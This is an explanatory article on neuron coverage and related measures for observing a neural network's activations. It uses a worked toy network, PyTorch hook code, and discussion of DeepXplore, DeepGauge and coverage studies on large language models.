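# Observing a neural network's internal state from training to prediction: neuron coverage and related measures

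## Internal state, training, prediction and test coverage

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into an output through many small calculations. Its internal state consists of weights, which are numbers the network acquires in training, and activations, which are the intermediate results those weights produce for a particular input. Engineers who build networks, and assessors who judge whether a network is fit for some use, would like to observe this state from training to prediction. The measure people most often offer them is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite (the set of inputs that testers run).

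Part of the demand comes from official guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), in its 2025 guide to evaluating systems built on large language models (networks that produce text), asks that verification be possible from the training phase through to use. The guide lists documents and logs for this purpose, such as model cards, data cards and records of what happened when evaluators entered test data. It does not mention neuron coverage, so anyone who offers coverage to meet this request still has to argue that it is relevant.

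### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron is one unit of a network that computes a single number from its inputs. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), from the body that certifies software testers internationally, describes the calculation in two steps. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then passes the sum through a non-linear formula, the activation function. In symbols:

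activation = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Engineers often count biases as weights because training adjusts both in the same way.

A popular choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Later neurons multiply this output by their own weights, so a neuron that outputs zero for an input has no influence on what follows.

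Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw values, the output layer holds the result, and the layers in between are hidden layers. In a fully connected network, each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. In other designs, it is less obvious what counts as a neuron. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies one small set of weights (a filter) at many positions in the picture, and one can count each position as a neuron or treat the whole filter as the unit. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some coverage criteria use a single neuron as their unit and others use a set of associated neurons. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which unit was counted.

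### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and four hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The output is y = h1 − h2. The network predicts class 1 if y is above 0 and class 0 otherwise. Its training data consist of four inputs, A to D.

| Training input | (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Class |
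|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For input D, for example, h3 computes 2 − 1 = 1 and passes it on. h4 computes 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, the closest any training input comes to activating it. So h4 outputs zero for every training input, and only an input whose two values add up to more than 3 would activate it.

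The output formula uses only h1 and h2. The other two hidden neurons, h3 and h4, have outgoing weights of zero, so their values don't affect the output. A measure that treats all four hidden neurons alike counts h3 and h4 as much as the two neurons that determine the class.

### What changes in training and what changes in prediction

Training begins with weights set to small random numbers. The training program passes the training data through the network, compares each output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One pass through the training dataset is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. Engineers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The model at the end of training is the trained model.

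Prediction, also called inference, means running the trained model on an input with its weights fixed. The network computes its activations afresh for each input, because they depend on the input as well as the weights. In the table above, a new input adds a row, while a training step changes the formulas at the heads of the columns and so may change every number below them.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured how much activations differ between inputs in LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The study used 100 pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits, and counted how many neurons were active for both images in each pair. About 84 of the network's 268 neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. The pattern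 of activations therefore carries information about the input, although even images of different digits shared more than half of their active neurons. The result comes from one small network on an easy task.

Weights stay fixed during prediction in what ISTQB calls locked systems, whose behaviour does not change after deployment. Adaptive systems keep learning in use, so there is no single trained model to compare against. Chatbots built on large language models fall in between, because their weights are fixed while they run but their developers update them from time to time.

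Even with fixed weights, a large network can produce slightly different activations for the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and hardware that does many calculations at once may do them in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding. A check that requires exactly identical activations may therefore fail when nothing important has changed.

### Three changes that an engineer may want to confirm

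"Has the network changed?" can mean three different things, so an engineer should first decide which one they are asking.

**The model file, between training and deployment.** Engineers typically convert, compress or compile a trained model to suit the target machine, which may be a cloud server or a chip in a car. The result is the deployed model. One common step is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time but can unintentionally change the network's behaviour. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) presents a testing tool and uses it, among other things, to search for inputs on which a network and its quantised version disagree. The internal state can also change without affecting the predicted classes. Suppose that a faulty converter turns the −3 in h4 into −2.5. Input D now gives h4 an activation of 0.5 instead of 0, but all four inputs keep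 their class.

Training and retraining are meant to change the learned weights, and the engineer wants to know what kind of change took place. Retraining may start again with new data. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further for a new task, and it may adjust all the layers, only some of them, or extra layers added for the purpose. ISTQB advises treating an updated locked system as a new system and testing it afresh. In the example network, suppose that retraining changes the output formula from y = h1 − h2 to y = h1 − 2·h2. Input D drops from class 1 to class 0, but every hidden activation in the table stays the same, so an engineer who had recorded only the hidden neurons would find no difference.

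Even if a network's weights stay the same after training, its inputs can change. A difference between the inputs in use and those in the training data is called a distribution shift, and ISTQB warns that when the shift is large, assumptions about performance and safety may no longer hold. Given the input (3, 2), the example network has hidden activations of 3, 2, 1 and 2, so h4 is active for the first time. The network predicts class 1, which fits the pattern in the training data, where class 1 goes with x1 being larger than x2. A network can therefore give a sensible answer while in an internal state that it never entered in training.

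Changes are easy to misclassify. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the text that a language model receives. This changes the model's input but not its weights, although to a user the model may seem to have learned something.

The three also require different evidence. Confirming that the weights and code in use match those of the trained model rules out an altered file but doesn't test the inputs. An engineer can't tell from unfamiliar activations alone which of the three has occurred, because an activation depends on both the weights and the input. To learn about either one from activations, the engineer has to hold the other fixed.

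### Code coverage, and why it does not carry over

Neuron coverage takes its name and motivation from code coverage, an older measure of how much of a program's source code a test suite executes. A tool adds counters to the program, runs the tests and reports the share of the code they reached. The units may be statements, branches (the two ways out of each if-statement) or whole paths through the program. Aviation authorities have long accepted strict forms of code coverage as part of certification.

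Testers measure code coverage because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If testers pick 32-bit numbers at random, each try has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it. But a coverage report would show that no test had entered the branch containing the fault, and a tester could then inspect it. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes covering a piece of code as a necessary condition for detecting the defects in it. It isn't a sufficient condition, because a test with n = 5 covers a line that divides by n but doesn't reveal that the line fails when n is zero.

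The trouble starts when testers apply the same tool to a neural network. Here is the example network as a programmer might write it in Python:

```
def relu(z):
    if z > 0:
        return z
    return 0

def classify(x1, x2):
    h1 = relu(x1)
    h2 = relu(x2)
    h3 = relu(x1 - x2)
    h4 = relu(x1 + x2 - 3)
    y = h1 - h2
    return int(y > 0)
```

Input A alone runs every line. It also takes both branches of the if-statement, because all four hidden neurons share one `relu` function, and A gives h1 a positive sum and h4 a negative one. B, C and D each bring statement and branch coverage to 100% on their own too. Testing could stop at 100% even though h4 had never been active.

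Large networks behave in the same way, and Odena and Goodfellow explain why. A basic network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by an operation on every element of the result. The software that carries these out may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes, and hardly at all on the values being processed. The software therefore often runs the same lines and takes the same branches for different inputs, even when the network behaves quite differently on them.

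Pei and colleagues checked this on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the Python code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough. The same ten inputs gave neuron coverage between 0.3% and 33.1%. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test is. The results are strong evidence that code coverage is a poor measure, since it can't be used to distinguish a good test suite from a poor one if it reaches 100% after one input. They are weaker evidence that neuron coverage is a good measure, because low coverage after ten inputs doesn't show whether raising it would uncover any faults.

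A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software into its statements and branches. The rules of a neural network are in its weights, which are learned in training and normally stored in a separate file. The same code runs the network whether the weights come from a month of training or a random number generator, and code coverage would be 100% in either case.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) observes that testers of ordinary software rely on coverage partly because they assume that inputs reaching the same part of the code are much alike, so one can stand for the rest. Testers can't rely on this assumption with neural networks, since inputs A and B run the same lines of the program above and get opposite answers. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong, show the problem more clearly because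 the original and altered inputs also look almost the same.

Activations might distinguish inputs that run the same lines of code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) states that every test exercises almost every neuron, but the neurons' output values vary. A coverage criterion for networks, which defines the parts or states of a model that count as exercised by a test suite, therefore has to use those values. Pei and colleagues proposed the first such criterion, neuron coverage, in 2017, treating neurons as the counterparts of program statements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found 89 studies in the line of work that followed, many of which replace neuron coverage with a more demanding criterion. Transformer-based language models have received much less attention, and *Unraveling the Efficacy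 of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* describes the use of neuron coverage on them as largely unexplored.

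## Recording internal state during training and prediction

Coverage criteria and comparisons between a network and its earlier versions both use recorded activations. To record them, an engineer chooses the layers, decides what counts as a neuron, and attaches recording code. The engineer then runs a fixed set of reference inputs through selected checkpoints, and later through the deployed model, and stores the results. A different choice at any step can change the numbers even if the network stays the same, so the record should include these choices along with the activations.

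### Which layers, and which side of the activation function

Software for building neural networks often splits a network into more layers than a diagram would show. One digit classifier in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* has two convolutional layers, four activation layers, a pooling layer, a flatten layer and two dense (fully connected) layers. The flatten layer only rearranges the numbers it receives, so a tool that counted every layer's output would count some values twice. Its coverage figure would then depend partly on how the programmer wrote the network.

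The activation function is often a separate layer, so the engineer can record the value before or after it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics* uses the value after the function, which is the activation in the strict sense. If the function is ReLU, the sum that goes into it holds more information, because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. The neuron h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) from the example network shows the difference. The last two columns show the same recordings after the converter fault that changes −3 to −2.5.

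| Training input | Sum in h4 | Activation of h4 | Sum after the fault | Activation after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fault shows up in the sums on all four inputs but in the activations only on D. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is the same whether it is computed from sums or activations, because a ReLU output is above zero exactly when the sum is. The choice matters for measures that count values below the lowest one in training. If a ReLU neuron was inactive for even one training input, its lowest activation is zero, and no later activation can be lower.

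### What counts as a neuron

In a convolutional network, the numbers that one filter produces across the image form a channel, also known as a feature map. A layer with 6 filters and 28 × 28 positions has 4,704 neurons if each number counts as a neuron, and 6 if each channel does. In the second case, the engineer has to reduce the 784 numbers in each channel to one, usually by taking their mean or maximum.

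Suppose a channel has only four positions, with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the threshold is 2. Coverage is 25% if each position is a neuron, 0% if the neuron is the channel's mean, and 100% if it is the channel's maximum. Counting by position also means that the same object activates different neurons when it moves across the picture. The mean avoids this problem but can hide a small object, because most positions contain only background.

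Transformers, the usual design for language models, have more internal values that could be recorded. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks, each with an attention module and a feed-forward network. The attention module gives each token three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. It compares queries with keys to score how relevant the tokens are to one another, and uses the scores to compute a weighted average of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The block joins their results and multiplies them by an output matrix. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

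Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage criteria on language models, count four outputs of each block as neurons:

- the joined results of the attention heads
- the same results after the output matrix
- the intermediate values of the feed-forward network, after its activation function
- the final output of the feed-forward network

Ren and colleagues leave out queries, keys and values because they regard these as steps in computing attention, not as units in their own right. This convention is reasonable but not the only one possible, and they suggest that future criteria might capture errors better by including them. Only the third item on the list comes straight from an activation function. The other three are weighted sums that can be negative, so, unlike with ReLU, a value of zero doesn't mean that the neuron is switched off.

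The neuron count depends heavily on the definition. Llama-2 7B, one of the models in the study, has 32 blocks. Three of the four outputs are 4,096 numbers wide and the intermediate one is 11,008 wide, which gives 23,296 neurons per block and 745,472 in all. Including queries, keys and values would add 12,288 per block, increasing the count by about half. Llama-2 also multiplies its intermediate values by the output of an extra matrix, so an engineer has to say whether they recorded the values before or after that multiplication.

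Each of these neurons has a separate value for every token. Ren and colleagues average these values over all the tokens in the input, much as one would average over the positions in a channel. The analogy holds because a transformer applies the same weights to every token, just as a filter does at every position. Averaging gives one number per neuron however long the text is, and it reduces computation and noise. But it also nearly erases brief activity. If a neuron outputs 10 for one token and 0 for the other 127, its average is about 0.08, and a threshold of 0.25 would count it as inactive.

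### Attaching the recording code

PyTorch, the framework behind many current models, divides a network into named modules and lets an engineer attach a hook to any of them. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time the module runs. This code records the output of a module named `hidden`:

```
traces = []

def record(module, inputs, output):
    traces.append(output.detach().clone())

handle = model.hidden.register_forward_hook(record)
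model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    model(reference_inputs)
handle.remove()
```

If `hidden` computes only the weighted sums and a separate module applies ReLU, the code records the values from before the activation function. The call to `clone` copies them. Without the copy, a ReLU that overwrites its input to save memory would also overwrite the recorded values, and the engineer would have activations labelled as sums.

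Several libraries make recording internal state more convenient. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a library that adds hooks to the modules a user selects and removes them after the run. But *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), which presents another toolkit, notes that every transformer implementation and library has its own conventions for locating an activation. A label such as "layer 12 output" may therefore refer to different values in two recordings. A safer label gives the module's full name, the shape of its output and the software version.

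### Reference inputs and checkpoints

The reference set is a fixed collection of inputs that the engineer runs through the network at every recording point. It is best to store them in the form the network receives, such as resized pixels or token IDs, because a change in data preparation would otherwise look like a change in the network.

There is no established rule for the size of the reference set. Ren and colleagues used 1,000 inputs for some experiments and 5,000 for others. They describe these sizes as a subjective compromise between stable results and the computation required, and they call for better guidelines. The choice of inputs also matters, because a reference set can reveal changes only in the parts of a network that it exercises. For example, if retraining changed the −3 in h4 to −4, every activation for inputs A to D would stay the same, since h4 is already inactive for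 all of them.

Engineers need to plan for recording before training starts. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), who present *iNNspector*, a system for finding faults in neural networks, criticize existing tools for restricting which data developers can access after training. Developers often have to set up logging by hand and retrain the model. Saved checkpoints avoid much of this trouble because engineers can run the reference set through old weights at any time. A checkpoint of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so keeping hundreds may be impractical, but keeping a few from the course of training and one from the end is practical.

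After deployment, the engineer has two recordings to make, one on the reference set to test the model and one on live inputs to learn about those inputs. Mixing the two in one log makes the result hard to interpret.

### Training mode and prediction mode

Some layers, usually dropout and batch normalisation, calculate differently during training than during prediction, so the same weights can give different activations for the same input.

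Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. In PyTorch, the dropout layer also scales up the remaining activations to keep the average the same. In prediction mode, the layer does nothing. Suppose the example network applied dropout at a rate of one half to its hidden neurons. Input D normally gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. In training mode, h1 would be either 0 or 4 and h2 either 0 or 2, so the output h1 − h2 could be 2, 4, −2 or 0. With the same weights, the network would predict class 1 in about half of the runs and class 0 in the rest.

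Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, it computes both from the current batch of inputs. For example, suppose an image gives a neuron a sum of 3. If the only other image in the batch gives it a sum of 1, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the rescaled value is (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If the other image gives it a sum of 5, the mean is 4 and the rescaled value is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Whether the neuron is active for the first image therefore depends on the other image in the batch. Prediction mode uses averages stored during training, so the other image has no effect.

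Recording a network in training mode can alter it. By default, PyTorch's batch normalisation updates its stored averages whenever it runs in training mode, even when no training is taking place. An engineer who forgets to switch to evaluation mode before recording may therefore change the network's later predictions.

In the code above, `model.eval()` selects prediction mode. The line with `torch.no_grad()` only saves memory, although people sometimes assume that it also changes the mode. *Inferno* (2024), a framework for networks that communicate in pulses, provides a safeguard by allowing hooks to be set to run in only one of the two modes. Whatever the tool, comparisons between checkpoints should use prediction mode throughout. Activations logged during training steps are useful for following the training, but they aren't comparable with activations from deployment.

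Most large language models normalise within a single input, and many use no dropout, so this problem largely doesn't affect them. But padding can cause a similar one. To process texts of different lengths together, software adds empty tokens to the shorter ones. If the recording code includes these in its average over tokens, a text's recorded activations will depend on the length of the longest text in its batch.

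### Storing traces or summaries

The most flexible option is to store the raw activation traces, because an engineer can calculate any measure from them later. Llama-2 7B has 745,472 of the neurons that Ren and colleagues count, so storing each neuron's activation averaged over a text's tokens takes about 3 MB per text at 4 bytes per number. A reference set of 5,000 texts takes about 15 GB. Without averaging, 5,000 texts of 128 tokens each would take about 1.9 TB.

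Summaries take less space, but the engineer has to decide in advance what to keep. *DeepGauge* (2018), which introduced several coverage criteria, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data, because computing every neuron's exact distribution would take too much computation. These two numbers per neuron take about 6 MB for all of Llama-2 7B. The range doesn't show how the values are distributed within it, so a neuron that only ever outputs 0 or 10 has the same range as one that takes every value in between. A single odd training input can also widen the range permanently. The tool in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics* also stores how many tests cover each unit, because two test suites can have similar total coverage even if one of them exercises some neurons only once.

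Neither kind of summary records how neurons vary together. A covariance matrix does, with one entry for each pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

covariance(i, j) = average of (ai − mean of ai) × (aj − mean of aj)

Here ai and aj are the activations of the two neurons, and the averages run over all inputs. A layer of 4,096 neurons needs 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million numbers, which take about 67 MB. A layer of 11,008 neurons needs about 485 MB. For all four outputs in all 32 blocks of Llama-2 7B, the total is about 22 GB, which is more than the model's weights take at 2 bytes each. The matrix is symmetrical, so only half of it needs to be stored, but even half can be larger than the raw traces. For a layer of 11,008 neurons, half the matrix takes about 242 MB, while the raw traces of 5,000 texts take 220 MB.

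Covariance matrices become economical when there are far more inputs than neurons, as there are over months of use. They are also easy to keep up to date. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a covariance-based criterion, lists among that criterion's design requirements that new inputs must not force a full recalculation. A standard method keeps the number of inputs n, the mean of the activations, and a running matrix C. When a new list of activations a arrives, n goes up by one and the program calculates:

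- d = a − mean
- mean = mean + d/n
- C = C + d × (a − mean), for every pair of neurons

The second line updates the mean, and the third line uses the updated mean. The covariance matrix is `C/n` at any moment, and the program can discard `a`.

Computing time grows in much the same way as storage. Ren and colleagues point out that every criterion requires running all the test inputs through the model, plus some computation of its own. This added computation is proportional to the number of inputs times the number of neurons for criteria that treat neurons one at a time, and grows with the square of the layer's width for covariance. They excluded some criteria based on combinations or paths of neurons because the computing time grows exponentially.

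The same study measured how long it took to generate 10,000 test texts with coverage as a guide. On classification tasks, this took about 97 seconds with neuron coverage and 265 seconds with three criteria combined. On tasks where the model writes text, it took about 2,146 and 7,702 seconds, respectively. These times are manageable for occasional tests, but would add up if an engineer repeated the tests for every checkpoint.

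### Recording a model in use

Recording slows a model down, which is a problem when it has to respond quickly to users. Hooks interrupt the optimized sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU), and the recorded values have to be moved to the computer's main memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown on three language models with 4 to 14 billion weights, using seven hooks per layer. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34.0% to 59.8% to the running time. Their tool, DMI-Lib, added 0.4% to 6.8%, because it copies the values to a reserved area of the GPU's memory and moves them to main memory in the background.

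These figures come from the tool's developers and hold only while the connection to main memory can keep up. In a more demanding test, with 325 hooks that included attention scores, DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. When this happens, an operator has to record fewer layers or fewer requests. In one test, skipping some requests cut the overhead from 692% to about 56%. But such a tool skips requests when the system is heavily loaded, so busy periods will tend to be underrepresented and the remaining records aren't a random sample of what users did.

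Tools for recording internal state while serving models are changing quickly. Yu and colleagues found that a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used serving system, made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. They cite version 0 of the plug-in, and *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a redesign that by default builds the recording into the GPU's prepared sequence of operations, so the earlier measurement may no longer apply.

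Even an operator with full access cannot record some values with hooks alone. Fast attention software combines several steps into one and never writes the attention scores to memory, so a hook cannot record them unless someone rewrites the software. Hooks can also slightly alter the result. When optimized software combines operations, it may keep intermediate numbers at high precision, and a hook placed between those operations forces the software to round and store them. In tests by Yu and colleagues on a small Qwen3 model, most hooks left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it when the model ran in a 16-bit number format, though not at 32 bits. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use the same hooks and number format. Converting a model for deployment also introduces numerical differences.

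### Who can record

Anyone who has the weights and can run the model can record its activations, although standard tools provide only some of them. According to Yu and colleagues, the text-generation functions of Hugging Face, a library and model collection, can return hidden states (the outputs of whole blocks), attention scores and the raw scores for the next token. They don't return the intermediate feed-forward values that Ren and colleagues count as neurons, so measuring coverage by that definition requires hooks. vLLM version 0.17.0 exposes some hidden states, but only while the model processes the prompt and only as part of a technique for speeding up generation. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software, has a debugging feature that returns internal values. Routine monitoring of such systems covers memory use, errors and response times, so ordinary logs are unlikely to contain activations.

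Customers of a closed model, whose provider keeps the weights private, normally receive only its outputs. Neuron coverage can't be calculated from these, even when they include probabilities for the most likely tokens as well as the text. Ren and colleagues had to restrict their study to open models for this reason. Researchers don't strictly need to have the weights themselves, since *NNsight and NDIF* also describes a service that runs open-weight models remotely and gives researchers access to their internals. The provider of a closed model could in principle give an assessor the same kind of access, or run the assessor's reference inputs itself and hand over the traces. The assessor would then also need evidence that the provider had recorded the same model that its customers use.

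## Measuring coverage neuron by neuron

A coverage criterion turns recorded activations into a single fraction. The simplest criteria consider each neuron separately. They differ in when they count a neuron as covered: when its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, takes values across the range seen in training, goes outside that range, or ranks among the highest in its layer. The threshold criterion is called neuron coverage, and *DeepGauge* introduced the others.

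### Neuron coverage

For a test suite T and a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with activation > t for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons)

Pei and colleagues illustrate the purpose of neuron coverage with an image classifier that has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown's face with a red nose for a car, a test suite without clowns won't reveal the error. But the error depends on the combination of a nose and the colour red. A photo of an ordinary face and a photo of a red car would cover both neurons, so a tester couldn't tell from neuron coverage that the clown was missing.

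In the example network, a test suite of inputs A and C produces the hidden activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). At a threshold of 0, the two inputs cover h1, h2 and h3, so neuron coverage is 3/4. At a threshold of 1, coverage is 0/4 because no activation is above 1.

Small differences in the definition can change the result. Pei and colleagues' formula uses the symbol for "all inputs", although their text makes clear that one input is enough. Taken literally, the formula would count only h1, which is active for both A and C, and coverage would be 1/4. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) count a ReLU neuron as active if its sum is zero or more, whereas the usual definition requires an output above zero. Input D gives h4 a sum of exactly zero, so D covers h4 only by their definition.

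### Criteria based on the training range

*DeepGauge* assumes that the training data largely determine what each neuron does. It treats values within the training range as the neuron's main function and values outside it as corner cases, and faults may lie in either region. Across inputs A to D, activations range from 0 to 2 for h1 and from 0 to 1 for h2 and h3, while h4 stays at 0.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** measures how thoroughly a test suite fills these ranges. It divides each range into k equal sections:

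k-multisection coverage = (number of sections that contain an activation for at least one input in T) ÷ (k × number of neurons)

With k = 2, the range of h1 is split at 1, and the ranges of h2 and h3 are split at 0.5. A and C both give h1 an activation of 1, which covers only its upper section if boundary values count as part of that section. h2 and h3 each have an activation of 0 on one of the two inputs and 1 on the other, so both of their sections are covered. Excluding h4, A and C cover 5 of the 6 sections, for a coverage of 5/6.

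This result depends on two conventions, because *DeepGauge* gives no rule for values on a dividing line or for ranges of zero width. Counting the 1 in both sections of h1 would raise coverage to 6/6. Including h4 would give 5/8, 6/8 or 7/8, depending on whether none, one or both of its zero-width sections count as covered.

In practice, the choice of k matters more. Each input falls into at most one section per neuron, so coverage can't exceed the number of inputs divided by k. *DeepGauge* tested two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 photos with k = 10,000. This limited coverage to 50%, and it came to 13.5% and 22.8%. On LeNet-5, 10,000 test images covered 68.5% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 37.2% with k = 10,000. The large networks were tested on half as many images, so a tester can't conclude from their lower coverage that the photos exercised them less thoroughly.

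**Strong neuron activation coverage** and **neuron boundary coverage** count activations outside the training range:

strong activation coverage = (number of neurons that go above their training maximum) ÷ (number of neurons)

boundary coverage = (number of neurons that go above their maximum + number that go below their minimum) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

A and C are training inputs, so they score zero on both. A new input, E = (3, 1), has hidden activations (3, 1, 2, 1). It takes h1, h3 and h4 above their training maximums, while h2 only equals its maximum. E alone therefore gives strong activation coverage of 3/4 and boundary coverage of 3/8.

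None of the four neurons can go below its range, because each has a training minimum of 0 and a ReLU output is never negative. Boundary coverage of the example network therefore can't exceed 4/8, so E's 3/8 is closer to the maximum than it looks. Recording the sums instead of the activations avoids this problem. For example, the input (0, 2) gives h3 a sum of −2, which is below its training minimum of −1, although its activation is 0, which is within its training range.

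Published figures show the effect. The share of neurons that went below their minimum is twice the boundary coverage minus the strong activation coverage. For the LeNet-5 in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics*, this share is 2 × 0.58% − 1.16% = 0%. For ResNet-50 in *DeepGauge*, it is 2 × 4.1% − 4.7% = 3.5%, probably because many of the 176 layers counted there have no ReLU.

Activations above the training range are less unusual than the term "corner case" suggests. Suppose that 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source. Leaving ties aside, each of the 70,000 images is equally likely to give a neuron its highest activation, so the highest one falls in the test set one time in seven. Strong activation coverage should then be about 14.3% even if the test set is ordinary. With exactly these numbers of images, *DeepGauge* measured 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9%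 on LeNet-5, although it measured 38.5% on LeNet-1, which has only 52 neurons. Many of the crossings were also small. Raising each neuron's upper boundary by half a standard deviation reduced the figure for LeNet-5 to 3.4%. Anyone using boundary crossings as a warning after deployment has to allow for this background rate.

### Top-k neuron coverage

Top-k neuron coverage needs neither a threshold nor training ranges:

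top-k coverage = (number of neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of neurons)

*DeepGauge* argues that the most active neurons indicate what a layer mainly does. The two most active hidden neurons are h1 and h3 for A, and h1 and h2 for C, so the suite {A, C} has top-2 coverage of 3/4. E activates h4, but h1 and h3 are still more active, so adding E doesn't change the coverage.

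| Criterion | A and C | A, C and E | E alone | Needs training ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | No |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 1 | 0/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | No |
| 2-multisection coverage, without h4 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | Yes |
| Strong activation coverage | 0/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Boundary coverage | 0/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | Yes |
| Top-2 coverage | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | No |

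E alone achieves full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but adding it to A and C does not increase 2-multisection coverage. To cover the remaining section, the tester would need an input like B, which gives h1 an activation of 0.

Top-k coverage can't fall as k increases, because a neuron among the ten most active in its layer is also among the thousand most active. Yet *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics* reports 82.40% for LeNet-5 with k = 10 and 4.93% with k = 1,000. Either the paper's tool calculates a different measure under the same name or the figures are wrong. An assessor who receives a coverage figure should therefore ask for the code that produced it.

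### How DeepXplore generated test inputs

Pei and colleagues also built a system, DeepXplore, that generates new test inputs. Nobody has labelled these inputs, so the system needs some way to recognize a wrong answer. It runs several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons. The procedure is:

1. Take an input that all the networks assign to the same class, c, and pick one of the networks at random.
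2. Pick a neuron that no test input has activated so far.
3. Keep the weights fixed and work out which small change to the input would most increase this quantity: (the other networks' total confidence in c) − λ1 × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ2 × (the neuron's activation).
4. Change the input slightly in that direction, within limits that keep it realistic. For images, one such limit allows only changes in brightness.
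5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen network disagrees with the others. Then save the input, note which neurons it activated, and start again with another input.

The constants λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the three terms. For example, suppose a second network has the same hidden neurons as the example network but the output h1 − 2·h2. For the input (2, 0.5), the outputs are 1.5 and 1, so both networks predict class 1. DeepXplore picks the second network as the one whose answer should change, and h4 as the neuron to activate. With λ1 = 1, and with outputs in place of confidence to keep the arithmetic simple, the first two terms sum to (h1 − h2) − (h1 − 2·h2) = h2, which increases with x2. Increasing x2 by 0.5 gives (2, 1), which is input D, where the first network still predicts class 1 but the second predicts class 0.

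The search for new activations contributed nothing to this step because h4 has a sum of −0.5 at the starting point. A tiny change in the input leaves its activation at zero, so there is no direction for the search to follow. The same is true of any ReLU neuron whose sum is below zero. This may be one reason Pei and colleagues found some neurons in fully connected layers very hard to activate. A filter counted as one neuron is easier to activate because it is usually active at some positions in the image.

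DeepXplore's results made neuron coverage well known. The fifteen networks had 132,057 neurons in all. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement, taking about a second for each on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. Retraining three digit classifiers with 100 of its inputs improved their accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining with random or adversarial inputs.

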